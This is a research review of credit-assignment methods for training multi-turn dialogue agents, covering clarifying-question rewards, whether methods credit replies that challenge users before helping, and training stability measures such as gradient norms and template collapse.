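A process reward can pay for a question as soon as the user answers, according to how much the answer narrows the possibilities. Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *ECHO*, test this with a number-guessing game. The agent has ten turns to identify a secret number, which is between 1 and 100 in training. It puts each question to one of five sources, all played by a language model that answers truthfully. The main reward is the fraction of remaining numbers that the answer rules out:

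reward = (numbers before − numbers after) / numbers before

The agent gets smaller rewards for asking new questions and choosing sources sensibly, and a bonus for finding the number, with a larger bonus for finding it sooner. Like MTDrive, ECHO normalises each turn's reward against those at the same turn number in the other rollouts, so a question gets no credit for later rewards. The GRPO version adds up the same rewards and gives every question the total.

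Replies at the same turn number can start from different states, which caused problems for MICA's returns. This affects ECHO less because its reward is a fraction. The reward for halving the possibilities is 0.5 whether 100 numbers were left or ten, so a good first question doesn't reduce the reward available for the second.

| 1.5-billion-parameter model | Numbers identified | New questions that ruled out nothing |
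|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.0% | 38.6% |
| GRPO | 14.7% | 39.2% |
| ECHO | 45.3% | 18.6% |

ECHO did slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far larger model with no training on the game, which identified 43.1%. The gap between ECHO and GRPO was consistent over three training runs of each, with success rates near the end of training of 66.1% for ECHO and 17.1% for GRPO. Since ECHO and GRPO used the same model and rewards, comparing them is a cleaner test of credit assignment than the BACE comparison.

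The game suits immediate credit unusually well. If a yes-or-no question splits the remaining numbers into fractions p and 1 − p, it rules out 2p(1 − p) of them on average. "Is it 50 or less?" rules out half of 100 numbers, while "Is it divisible by 10?" rules out only 18% on average. Halving is also the best plan for the whole game, because all the numbers are equally likely, every question takes one turn and the agent can ask about any range at any time. The agent trained with ECHO learned roughly this strategy. About 61% of the answers it received were about ranges, compared with 23% for the agent trained with GRPO.

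Nath and colleagues' second task is less favourable to questions. One agent builds a structure from blocks, following descriptions from three others, and can ask them to clarify. A correct move earns a reward for the progress it makes, while a clarifying question always earns −0.05 and an illegal move earns −0.15. ECHO gives a question no credit for a correct move that follows it. ECHO again outperformed GRPO, but correct moves earn their reward immediately, so this result doesn't show that the agent learned when to ask.

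### What the theorem proves

Nath and colleagues also prove that no calculation can recover each reply's advantage from the conversation's total alone. If A is the true advantage of the reply at some turn and G is the total, then the best possible estimate based only on G has this average squared error:

smallest error = average of Var(A | G)

The error is above zero whenever conversations with the same total score have replies at that turn whose advantages differ. Suppose one conversation opens with a useful question followed by a redundant one, and another has them in the opposite order. Both finish with the same score, so any method that uses only the score must give the two opening questions equal credit.

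The theorem limits how accurately a shared score can credit a single reply. Training with a shared score can still produce the right behaviour, because the errors can average out. The theorem also doesn't show that ECHO's credit is correct, since the information gained in one turn can differ from the advantage too.

A companion result concerns tasks where each answer determines the next correct action. The researchers construct one in which an agent that ignores the answers succeeds with probability at most 2^(1−d) over d turns, or 1 in 512 for ten turns, while an agent that uses them always succeeds. This shows why an agent needs to respond to the answers, but a model trained with GRPO also reads the whole conversation. The result doesn't show which way of assigning credit would teach it to use the answers.

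### Measuring information without a list

Most dialogues have no list of possibilities to shrink. *CIGAsk*, the method that Li and colleagues developed for clarification dialogues, measures information through a frozen copy of the language model:

information gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(correct answer | same conversation without it)

If the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 40%, the gain is log 4, or 1.39. The method multiplies this by 0.3 and compares it with the gains from other questions in the group. It then adds the result to the advantage that the whole conversation gets from the final answer.

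In one example, a user asks for an operating loss from a table that covers two years. An untrained model asks for "more context", the user repeats the request, and the model answers incorrectly. The trained model asks which period the user means and, with that information, gives the right figure.

A separate bonus teaches the model when to ask. Training adds 0.3 to the reward if the model asks about an ambiguous request, and subtracts 0.3 if it asks about a clear request or doesn't ask about an ambiguous one. This requires labeling every training request as ambiguous or clear. The table shows results on 1,952 questions about financial reports, where the answer score measures word overlap with the correct answer.

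| Rewards besides the final answer | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Information gain improved the answer score by about 0.05 with or without the bonus, but by itself did little to make the model ask questions. The starting model never asked any, and a method can't credit a question that never appears in a rollout. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's starting model, by contrast, asked whenever it should. The starting model may therefore be part of the reason credit assignment seems to fail in one experiment and not in another. Each CIGAsk figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

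Freezing the scoring model was important. When Li and colleagues used the model being trained to score its own questions, the answer score was 0.607, lower than when they kept the ambiguity bonus but removed the information reward. They attribute this to the scoring changing with every update, so that the same question can earn different credit later in training.

### Adding a look ahead

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) study requests that are missing several pieces of information. They took 4,930 real requests to a commercial assistant, marked the user's goals and details in each, and removed some of those goals and details. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about economics became "Help me work on this article". Two human annotators thought at least 96% of a sample of such requests called for a question. The seven untrained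 language models responded with a question to fewer than 11%.

The training method DialogGRPO maps out possible conversations in advance. At each point, a stronger language model proposes several questions and a simulated user answers them. The method treats two conversations as the same state if the agent has uncovered the same information in both, whatever the order. An agent can uncover six missing pieces of information one at a time in 720 orders, but there are only 64 possible sets of known pieces. Merging conversations this way avoids much of the computation that branching would require, and training needs no further simulation.

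A question that uncovers something new earns:

reward = immediate gain + average result of sampled continuations

The immediate gain is the number of new pieces of information a question elicits, up to a limit. Each continuation is scored by how well the final answer covers what the user wanted, minus a penalty for length. DialogGRPO then compares the question with alternatives from the same state.

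| Reward | Answer coverage, goal missing | Answer coverage, goal and details missing | New pieces per question, goal missing | New pieces per question, goal and details missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Immediate gain only | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Lookahead only | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Removing the lookahead reduced answer coverage by 0.06 and 0.07, though the agent still uncovered almost as much per question. It seems to have asked for facts that were easy to collect but less useful for the final answer. The immediate gain mostly helped the agent collect more per question, which it can also do by asking several questions in one message. A real user might find that tiring, but the simulated user answers everything that matches.

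With DialogGRPO, the agent asked a question after about 88% to 91% of the vague requests but only 5.2% of the complete ones. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much these results vary across training runs. They also didn't compare DialogGRPO with GRPO on whole conversations, so the experiment shows the value of the lookahead term but not how much the method gains over a shared score.

The lookahead may also overestimate a question's value. The stronger model that proposes the follow-up questions can see what information is missing, but the agent can't, so the same question may be much less useful when the agent has to write the follow-up itself.

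### A question that reveals nothing by itself

In this invented example, a customer wants to exchange one of four jackets, each equally likely to be the right one. The rewards are the same as in Khebour and Krishnaswamy's task.

| Opening question | Jackets ruled out at once | What happens next | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How much did it cost?" | 2 | The other two cost the same and the customer can't tell them apart, so the agent guesses | −0.1 |
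| "Do you still have the receipt?" | 0 | The customer says yes, the agent asks for the item number, and it identifies the jacket | 0.8 |

Immediate information gain is higher for the first question, although the second is worth 0.9 more. ECHO would therefore train the agent to ask about the price. It would reward the request for the item number, but only in rollouts where the agent had already asked about the receipt. CIGAsk would have a similar bias, because the reply "Yes, I do" hardly changes the probability of the correct jacket. Its shared advantage from the final answer would still give the receipt question some credit.

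DialogGRPO simulates what follows a question only if the question itself uncovers new information. Otherwise, it records the question as unproductive and assigns it the average lookahead value of the state minus a penalty, however useful the receipt would have been.

One remedy is to add up the information gained from each turn onwards. The price question gains one bit now and none later, while the receipt question gains none now and two bits later, so the totals correctly rank the receipt question higher. The error comes from counting only one turn, so a method like MICA, which includes later rewards, could use information gain without making that error.

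GRPO credits the receipt question through the final result, and this credit is noisy because all turns share one score. ArCHer and BACE can credit the question through their critics, provided the critic's estimate reflects that the customer now has the receipt at hand. The conversation text contains this fact, but BACE's count of remaining jackets doesn't, because all four are still possible. A critic that relied mainly on the count, as the trained one did, would register no progress.

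Rewarding immediate gain is enough when each useful question narrows the possibilities by itself and doesn't restrict what the agent can find out next. This is true of the number game and roughly true of Khebour and Krishnaswamy's task, where the oracle chooses each question by how well it splits the remaining objects. Even when a conversation in that task needs three questions, the first usually makes visible progress. GRPO and ArCHer failed because they stopped too early, and BACE succeeded by continuing until one object remained. We can't infer from this whether BACE would learn to ask for the receipt.

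## Which methods reward a reply that upsets the user before it helps?

A clarifying question uses up a turn, but a challenging reply can make the user feel worse, and many rewards for emotional support measure how the user feels. In the four invented support conversations, opening with a challenge is worth 3.5 on average and opening with comfort is worth 2.5. GRPO's shared score ranks the two openings correctly on average, and so does an accurate critic. Methods that give extra weight to a reply's immediate effect can reverse the order.

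### The invented conversations under MICA

Suppose the four conversations form one group. Their twelve rewards have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.16. Normalising the immediate rewards over the group gives every challenge opening (−2 − 1)/2.16 = −1.39 and every comforting opening (2 − 1)/2.16 = +0.46, whatever happens later.

MICA averages this score with the normalised return from the same turn. The returns are higher for challenging openings, at +0.15 against −0.15, but the immediate rewards are higher for comforting ones by a much wider margin. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, the combined score averages −0.62 for challenging openings and +0.15 for comforting ones, so training would teach the model to comfort. The successful challenge in conversation A gets only +0.08, the same as the comforting opening in D, although A ends six points better.

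The challenge has a return one point higher than comfort, and dividing by the spread of 3.24 gives a lead of 0.31. Comfort has an immediate reward four points higher, and dividing by 2.16 gives a lead of 1.85. To rank the challenge above comfort, the weight on returns must therefore exceed 1.85/(1.85 + 0.31), or about 0.86. With MICA's actual discount of 0.95, it must exceed about 0.90.

Zhang and colleagues tried every weight on returns from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on Qwen2.5-7B, with five trials of each. Models trained with weights between 0.5 and 0.7 passed the most EMPA cases, averaging 9.0 of 30 at a weight of 0.5, compared with 8.0 using immediate rewards alone and 8.4 using returns alone. Conversations also grew longer as the weight rose, from about 27 turns to 32. The best weights on this benchmark are lower than the invented example requires. But a developer who wanted to protect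 replies that challenge the user could probably use a higher weight, since even returns alone passed only 0.6 fewer cases on average than a weight of 0.5.

The example may also make MICA look worse than it is, because MICA's judge scores understanding, comfort and encouragement separately. Suppose a user starts at (−8, −6, 0), with understanding as the greatest need. A challenge that adds two points of understanding and removes one point of comfort reduces the distance from 10 to 9.22, so the immediate reward is +0.78. MICA can therefore reward a painful insight straight away if the judge recognises it as an insight. The reversal remains a risk when the judge can't yet detect a challenge's value.

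### When CTC-GRPO turns good credit negative

Under CTC-GRPO's formula, a reply in a conversation that went better than the group's average still gets negative credit if:

15 · (mean process reward − reply's process reward) > shared advantage

For example, suppose a challenge makes the user four points more upset and four points less trusting, for a process reward of −0.04. Each of the seven other replies in the conversation does the opposite and earns +0.04. The mean is 0.03, so the challenge is 0.07 below it, which lowers its advantage by 1.05. If half the group's conversations end equally well and half equally badly, replies in the good ones share an advantage of +1. A challenge in one of those conversations therefore ends up with an advantage of −0.05, and training would make it slightly less likely even if it was the reason the other seven replies worked.

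The challenge is less likely to be penalized when its conversation scores well above the others. If that conversation is the only one of eight to succeed and the other seven score the same, its shared advantage is +2.65, and the challenge still receives most of that.

The wrong opening can receive more credit even without such a change of sign. The table still uses GRPO's shared advantages, with one point in the invented example assumed to be worth 0.01 of process reward. The scales differ between rows, so values can be compared only within a row.

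| Credit for the opening reply | Challenge that works (A) | Challenge that fails (C) | Average challenge | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True advantage | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| GRPO | +1.54 | −1.23 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Immediate rewards only | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.39 | +0.46 |
| MICA | +0.08 | −1.31 | −0.62 | +0.15 |
| CTC-GRPO | +0.84 | −1.48 | −0.32 | +0.02 |

CTC-GRPO gives the successful challenge clearly positive credit, but on average it still favours comfort whenever a point is worth more than about 0.005 of process reward. These results follow from the formulas. Neither paper measured how much credit its method gave to challenging replies in training.

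### The boundary-holding scenes in EIBench

The closest available evidence is EIBench's "Defense" scenes. Zhu and colleagues report their experiment on Qwen3-8B separately for each kind of scene.

| Scene | Before training | No process reward | Process reward, not centred | Full CTC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support (comforting after a bad event) | −43.3 | −6.2 | +23.6 | +43.5 |
| Repair (after the agent's own mistake) | −35.9 | −14.1 | +7.8 | +15.6 |
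| Charm (building rapport) | +14.6 | +22.6 | +14.2 | +37.8 |
| Defense (holding a boundary) | −21.4 | −16.0 | −2.0 | +0.2 |

Adding the centred process reward gained 49.7 points in Support but only 16.2 in Defense. Centring alone added 19.9 points in Support and 2.2 in Defense. A refusal often scores lower than the rest of its conversation, so we would expect smaller gains in Defense if CTC-GRPO were penalising useful refusals. But these are single training runs, and there are several other explanations.

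One possible reason Defense gained little from the process reward is that it offers less room to improve. The trained model scored +0.2 in Defense, higher than any of the 15 untrained models, the best of which scored −2.4. In Support it scored +43.5, lower than four of them. Charm also gained only 15.2 points from the process reward, although building rapport with a stranger rarely requires upsetting them.

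The simulator's instructions also limit progress. In one published Defense scenario, a user called Lin wants a friend to cut someone out of a weekend plan. The simulator must not let Lin soften for the first three or four turns, whatever the friend says, and training conversations last at most eight turns. Each reply can normally change upset or trust by at most eight points.

Setbacks are also riskier when trust starts low. If trust starts at 15, with success defined as 50 and breakdown as 0, losing five points takes the user a third of the way to breakdown, while gaining five takes them only a seventh of the way to success.

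A more basic problem is that good replies in Defense may not need to upset anyone. In one test, a customer demands a refund 35 days after buying something with a 14-day refund limit. The untrained model repeats the rule at each of the three turns shown, and the conversation scores −0.81. The trained model says the situation sounds frustrating, asks what went wrong, and offers account credit and a request to fix the missing feature, and that conversation scores +0.38. The trained model found a more tactful way to keep to the refund limit, so its success doesn't show that training can credit a reply that upsets the user at first.

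The Defense score also combines only the user's final upset and trust. It doesn't separately measure whether the agent kept its boundary, so an agent could raise its score by giving in. Zhu and colleagues consider the offer in the refund case to be within policy, but the average scores can't show how often the agent kept its boundary.

The paper uses the same turn weight of 15 in every scene and suggests trying different weights. If a lower weight improved Defense but made Support worse, that would be better evidence of a credit-assignment problem than the current gap between scenes.

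### When the test itself penalises distress

Even perfect credit assignment can't reward a reply that upsets the user before it helps if the outcome measure treats every setback as a failure. An agent can still pass EMPA if its challenge sets the user back for four turns in a row, but it fails after a fifth, even if the conversation might have ended well.

The rule probably affects few challenges, since most shouldn't take five turns to start helping. The continuous score in *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) is a broader concern because it includes measures of how direct the path to improvement was and how many turns had a positive effect. Two conversations can therefore reach the same state and get different scores because one upset the user before helping.

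EMPA doesn't only reward pleasantness. Its designers replaced 98 replies with empty empathy, motivational slogans or psychological jargon, and the measured benefit fell in 82% of cases. They also left 251 replies unchanged but altered what the user needed, and the score fell in 72.5% of cases. A judge whose scores depend on the user's needs could credit a well-timed challenge, but neither test included one.

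Other evaluation scales favour immediate comfort more strongly. The rubric in *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026) gives its lowest mood grade to replies that trigger frustration, defensiveness or obvious discomfort. Used as a process reward, it would penalise the challenge about the sister's wedding as soon as the user answered, "So it's my fault now." *Beyond Compliance* (2026) counts how often a counsellor provokes resistance, as an indirect sign of poor intervention, and separately rates whether the counsellor uses that resistance to move the session forward. A reward that combined the two measures would at least let a good follow-up make up for an unwelcome reply.

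Rewarding the user's final mood doesn't always favour agreeing with the user. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026) describes one conversation in which a model trained with RLVER endorses a user's hostile account of a conflict, and the user's emotion score falls to 10. Another trained model identifies the user's wish to have their creative work appreciated and offers a different view of the conflict, and the score reaches 98. With the untrained model, the score ends at 45. This is a single example, and the paper doesn't report that the different view made the user feel worse first.

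The timing of a challenge also matters. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a fixed scoring rubric is unsuitable because a user may need reassurance first, then understanding, then practical guidance. A rubric that changes with the user's needs could stop penalising a challenge for offering little comfort once comfort is no longer the priority, but this would still require a way to detect when that shift has happened.

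### Training counsellors not to confront

Training against harsh replies can also remove useful ones. In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) studied this problem in motivational interviewing, a counselling style for people considering a change such as drinking less. When clients argue against changing, the counsellor should reflect their view back to them and respect their right to decide, while keeping the change under discussion. Counsellors can fail by dropping the subject (capitulation) or by arguing and lecturing (confrontation).

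Chen and colleagues took 452 moments from counselling transcripts where a client was arguing against change, and kept 142 for testing. For each version of their training data, they chose which kind of failure to use as the rejected reply. They then trained models with DPO and had a separate language model compare the trained models' replies with the untrained model's. A score of 50% means the trained and untrained models did equally well.

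| Version of Qwen3-8B | Keeps the goal alive | Respects the client's autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 45% | 81% |
| Imitating good replies | 35% | 52% |
| DPO against capitulation | 52% | 53% |
| DPO against both failures | 42% | 58% |
| DPO against confrontation | 40% | 61% |

Penalising confrontation made the model more respectful but less persistent. Persistence also fell in the two other models tested, to 39% and 38%. Respect for autonomy rose to 55% in one of them and stayed at about 51% in the other.

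In one example, a client says they have five or six drinks, but spread over the whole evening. The untrained model points out that this can still be binge drinking and asks how the client feels about that. The trained model calls the client's remark a good point and drops the concern. Across the test, phrases that pushed the client towards change appeared in 22% of the trained model's replies, down from 31%.

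Penalising capitulation did little, probably because the models rarely capitulated before training. When Chen and colleagues sampled the untrained models' replies, 24% to 60% were confrontational and only 3% to 9% were capitulations. For two of the models, they could collect only 20 and 47 training pairs involving capitulation, so those results are weak evidence of what a larger dataset would do.

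They attribute the loss of persistence to preference training, because a prompt raised respect for autonomy without a statistically significant drop in persistence. This evidence is limited because the prompt's 45% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, which includes the 40% from training against confrontation. Training on good replies alone, with no rejected ones, lowered persistence further, to 35%. The loss may therefore come partly from the training examples or from fine-tuning in general.

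Letting DPO move the model further from the original made the trade-off between persistence and respect much larger. Persistence fell to 26% and respect rose to 73%. This supports the view that optimising more strongly against confrontation makes the model less persistent.

The judge is also a source of uncertainty. Three people with counselling training agreed only weakly about which replies kept pursuing the goal. When they compared pairs of replies, their majority choice matched the judge's in 76% of decided cases on persistence and 71% on autonomy.

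The study tests single replies, so it doesn't compare ways of assigning credit over a conversation. Its confrontational replies are also failures by the standards of motivational interviewing, not examples of good challenge. But it shows how a training signal aimed at bad challenges can weaken a related skill. A process reward that penalises every reply that makes the user more upset could have the same effect.

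Transcripts of human counsellors show why persistence alone isn't a good target. Chen and colleagues' training-data judge also scored therapists' replies from sessions that experts had rated as high or low quality. On a scale from 0 to 3, respect for the client averaged 1.56 in the good sessions and 0.49 in the poor ones, while persistence was slightly higher in the poor sessions (1.95 against 1.66). Because the experts rated the quality of the session and not whether the client later got better, these results can't show whether clients benefit when a counsellor upsets them and then repairs the relationship.

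### A separate planner for resistant clients

*When Clients Stop Following* (Qin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents STREAMS, in which the agent can choose to confront the user. A planner called the Thinker selects one of 15 strategies, including reassurance, redirection and confrontation, and a second model writes the reply. DeepSAGE similarly separates intention from wording.

Qin and colleagues first trained the planner on 2,000 synthetic counselling conversations. They then trained it with PPO, using one reward for improving the client's emotions and another for moving through the stages of a session. An unwelcome strategy can therefore earn reward for moving the session forward even when the client's mood falls. PPO's critic can also help credit the strategy with later rewards. But the planner is penalised for choosing confrontation at the wrong stage, in addition to any penalty for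 worsening the client's mood.

Each simulated client has written beliefs about themselves, other people and therapy, which give them specific reasons to resist. If a reply confirms one of their negative expectations, the client becomes defensive or avoids the subject. Four specialists in cognitive behavioural therapy rated 120 of these conversations. With the language model that Qin and colleagues used in the main tests, the simulator's predicted changes in emotion matched the specialists' judgement 81% of the time. This is reasonable though imperfect support for the simulator's turn-by-turn reactions, which credit assignment depends on.

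In tests with 30 resistant clients, PPO training reduced the share of client messages showing resistance from 28% to 23%. When GPT-5.4 wrote the replies, the share fell from 21% to 19%. Both reductions are modest, and less resistance isn't necessarily better. Qin and colleagues argue that general-purpose chatbots often keep clients cooperative by avoiding difficult subjects, while STREAMS still uses redirection and confrontation.

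Four licensed practitioners also rated 30 conversations per system on a five-point scale. The trained planner with its original writer scored 4.23 for handling resistance and 3.51 for helping the client make progress afterwards. With GPT-5.4 as the writer, the scores were 4.31 and 4.05. The larger gain in progress suggests that choosing a suitable strategy isn't enough if the writer carries it out too rigidly.

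Qin and colleagues say these ratings contradict an automatic judge that preferred general-purpose chatbots. But the practitioners rated only the four versions of STREAMS and two specialist counselling models, not the general-purpose chatbots on their own, so their ratings can't show whether the judge ranked those chatbots too highly.

STREAMS is good evidence that a trained planner can handle resistance well in simulation. It doesn't show that PPO correctly credited confrontation for later improvement, because it didn't compare PPO with another credit-assignment method under the same reward or measure what happened after individual confrontations.

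### What a direct test would need

A direct test would use simulated users whose reactions to being challenged are known in advance. Some would feel worse and then improve, while others would only feel worse. The two groups should look alike in the transcript when the agent decides whether to challenge them, and their proportions should vary so that challenging is sometimes better on average and sometimes worse. The delay before improvement should also vary.

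Researchers could measure the correct credit by replaying each conversation many times from just before the agent's choice, both with a reply that challenges the user and with one that comforts them. They could then apply GRPO, MICA, CTC-GRPO and a trained critic to the same conversations and see which methods rank the two replies correctly. This comparison would show whether the reversals in the invented example occur at realistic reward sizes, and much of it could be done before training any agents.

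A second stage would train agents with each method, using the same rewards and the same starting model. The starting model would have to challenge users some of the time, because training can only credit challenges that occur. The main result would be how often the trained agents challenged users when it helped and when it did harm, since an average mood score could hide both kinds of error. Human raters should also check that the users' reactions are believable, especially their recovery after a challenge.

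Parts of this design already exist. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) compares alternative replies to the same conversation, but it does so by the user's emotion in the next message, the measure most likely to undervalue a challenge. REFUEL continues the conversation to the end after each alternative, but Gao and colleagues used it for general instructions and reasoning tasks. None of the studies discussed here has combined these parts to test credit for challenging replies, and no other published study appears to have.

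## How stable is training under each method?

A method that credits the right replies is of little use if training breaks down before the agent learns from them. Researchers use "stable" to mean at least four different things, and a training run can be stable in one sense but not the others.

Stable training can mean that gradients stay bounded. The gradient norm measures how large an update the current batch would produce, and a sudden spike often means that a few samples are changing the model a lot. Stability can also mean that reward doesn't fall late in training. Some studies instead check whether results agree across *seeds*, meaning repeated training runs that differ only in their random draws. Finally, stability can mean that the model's behaviour stays varied and responsive instead of collapsing into repetition. The other measures can miss this collapse, because a model that sends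 every user the same comforting message could have small gradients, steady reward and identical results across seeds.

Dialogue studies cover only part of this question, so much of the evidence comes from agents that play games or use tools. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained agents on three small games and an online shop. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) followed up in *RAGEN-2* with a new way to detect repetition. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling*, introduced SORL, a method for stabilizing training, mainly for search agents. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SeeUPO*, studied agents that operate apps and call functions.

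| Method or study | Tasks | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| MICA | Emotional support | Gradient norms, reward during training, test scores over three runs |
| CTC-GRPO | Emotional support, holding boundaries | Reward during training |
| BACE, compared with GRPO and ArCHer | Clarifying questions | Test scores over five runs |
| RAGEN | Games, online shop | Gradient norms, reward during training, variety of outputs |
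| RAGEN-2 | Planning, maths, web, code | Variety of outputs, and whether they depend on the input |
| SORL | Search, medical questions, maths | Gradient norms, success during training (main comparisons over three runs) |
| SeeUPO | Apps and function calls | Success during training |

### Gradient norms in MICA

Zhang and colleagues tracked training with each half of MICA's formula alone and with both together. The table gives the approximate reward at which training levelled off in each case.

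| Model | Immediate rewards only | Returns only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −10 | −15 | −5 |

The gradient norm for Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 8.1 when training used immediate rewards alone, but stayed below 2 throughout when training combined them with returns. Training on returns alone was also steadier than training on immediate rewards alone, but it reached a lower reward than the combination on both models.

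Zhang and colleagues attribute the spikes to the number of rewards in each comparison. In any set of n numbers, none can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean. MICA compares a return with those at the same turn in the other three conversations, so the normalised value can't exceed √3, or 1.73. It compares an immediate reward with every reward in the group. Four conversations of 15 turns give 60 rewards, so the limit is √59, or 7.7, and one unusual reward can cause a much larger update. If the two values are weighted equally, their combination can't exceed 4.7. These are extremes rather than typical values, so they show only that spikes could arise this way.

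The proof that MICA's combination never varies more than either half assumes that each half has a variance of 1. If the correlation between them is c and returns have weight α, then:

variance of the combination = 1 − 2α(1 − α)(1 − c)

With equal weights, the variance is (1 + c)/2, so two uncorrelated halves give a variance of 0.5 and advantages that are typically 29% smaller. Smaller updates may therefore explain some of MICA's stability, but the drop from 8.1 to below 2 is too large for them to explain all of it.

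Credit estimates can have low variance and still be wrong. In the four invented support conversations, normalised immediate rewards give the opening challenge the same score whether it works or fails, so the score has no variance, but it has the wrong sign. GRPO's score varies widely but is correct on average. Checking whether the credit is correct would require replay from a restored state, as Zhang describes.

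### What MICA's weight sweep measures

When Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on returns, the spread of results changed more than the average. With no weight on returns, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 8.0 EMPA passes with a standard deviation of 2.55. It averaged 9.0 passes with a standard deviation of 0.71 at half weight, and 8.4 passes with a standard deviation of 0.55 with returns alone.

This is evidence that returns make training more repeatable only if each of the five "independent trials" at each weight trained a new model. The paper doesn't specify whether they did or whether they tested the same model again. Repeated tests seem more likely. Two passes through 727 scenarios in batches of 16 take about 91 training steps, and the judge needs about half an hour per step, so training 55 models one after another would take more than 100 days for the judging alone. If the trials were repeated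 tests, the standard deviations measure only how much a model's results vary from test to test.

The sweep's results also differ from those of the paper's main comparison, which used three seeds. In the main comparison, every run trained on immediate rewards alone passed exactly 6 cases. The published averages and spreads imply that every run trained on returns alone passed 6 or 7, while every such trial in the sweep passed 8 or 9. Something other than chance probably differed between the two experiments, so the large spread at zero weight is weak evidence that immediate rewards make training unreliable.

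Conversations grew about five turns longer across the sweep, which Zhang and colleagues see as a move towards sustained support. Part of the increase could come from avoiding five setbacks in a row, which end the test under EMPA's rules. But conversations also grew longer in the cases the model passed, where a longer conversation means the user's needs took longer to meet.

### Near-tied scores and CTC-GRPO's floor

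In CTC-GRPO, Zhu and colleagues never divide by a standard deviation of less than 0.1, so that simulator noise in near-tied groups doesn't produce full-sized updates. Outcomes range from −1 to +1. Suppose half the conversations in a group score 0.30 and half score 0.32. The standard deviation is 0.01, so ordinary GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1. With the 0.1 minimum, they get −0.1 and +0.1. A group with a standard deviation of 0.3 is unaffected.

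| Scene | With the floor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Support | +43.5 | +30.2 |
| Defense | +0.2 | −11.1 |
| Repair | +15.6 | +10.1 |
| Charm | +37.8 | +37.2 |
| Average | +22.4 | +14.4 |

Zhu and colleagues noticed near-tied groups during training in Support and Defense, the two scenes where removing the floor did the most damage. This supports the explanation, but each column comes from a single training run.

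In a near-tied group, the floor shrinks the advantage that all replies in a conversation share but leaves the adjustment for individual turns at full size. A reply whose process reward is 0.07 below its conversation's mean still loses 1.05, about ten times the shared advantage of 0.1 in the example. In such groups, CTC-GRPO therefore trains almost entirely on the immediate effects of replies and gives little credit for benefits that come later.

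The other weakened versions of CTC-GRPO failed differently. The one without centring improved and then declined, whereas the one without any process reward stopped improving after about 80 of its 250 steps and fluctuated at a low level. A developer who looked only at the final scores would miss this difference. It matters because saving an earlier version of the model can rescue a run that declines but not one that stalls.

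### The echo trap

Wang and colleagues describe a collapse they call the *echo trap*, in which training reinforces a few rewarded patterns of reasoning until the model repeats them everywhere. In a simple game of choosing between options with uncertain payoffs, the model began with varied reasoning about what each option might mean, but later in training it gave nearly the same answer every time.

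Changes in the spread of rewards between attempts at the same task, or in the *entropy* of the outputs (how unpredictable they are), may give early warning of collapse. On Frozen Lake, a grid-crossing game with random movement, the spread dropped sharply at step 40 of PPO training, and average reward collapsed at step 90. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the spread and average reward fell together near step 10, so the spread gave no warning. Once gradient norms spiked, recovery was unlikely.

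A falling spread is also hard to interpret, because it happens when an agent succeeds at nearly every attempt. Performance on Frozen Lake was close to its best when the spread fell.

A critic helped in some tasks. PPO collapsed later than GRPO in the payoff game and Sokoban, but GRPO was steadier on Frozen Lake, and both learned well in the online shop. Wang and colleagues suggest that Frozen Lake's randomness makes the value of a state hard to learn. If so, state values could also be hard for a critic to learn when a simulated user reacts unpredictably.

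Their main remedy is to train only on the tasks whose rewards vary most. On Frozen Lake, keeping the top 75% of tasks delayed PPO's collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top half prevented it. GRPO benefited less. In dialogue, this filter would keep scenarios where a challenge sometimes works, which are worth learning from. It would also keep scenarios where rewards vary only because the simulator is erratic, and drop any that the agent always fails in the same way.

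#### Varied wording that ignores the user

Entropy can stay high while a model stops paying attention to its input, a failure that Wang and colleagues call *template collapse*. A support agent might have twenty ways of saying "That sounds really hard" and use them with everyone. Its replies to any one user would look varied, but they would reveal nothing about who that user was. The total variety of outputs has two parts:

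H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Here X is the input and Z is the model's reasoning. H(Z | X) is how much the reasoning varies for a given input, which is what entropy measures track. I(X; Z) is how much the reasoning depends on the input.

To estimate how much the reasoning depends on the input, the researchers check which input in the batch makes a given piece of reasoning most probable under the model. If the reasoning ignores the input, this check picks the correct input only by chance, which is 1.6% of the time with 64 inputs. One version of the measure had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative.

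They trace the collapse to tasks where all attempts earn similar rewards. When they sorted tasks by the spread of rewards, the gradient from the reward grew with the spread, but the gradient from the terms that keep the model varied and close to its starting point stayed the same. These terms therefore dominate the update on tasks with little spread. Filtering out such tasks improved both input dependence and performance.

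The same matching test could work for dialogue, with replies in place of reasoning. It would need care, because a reply that only repeats the user's words is easy to match to the right conversation.

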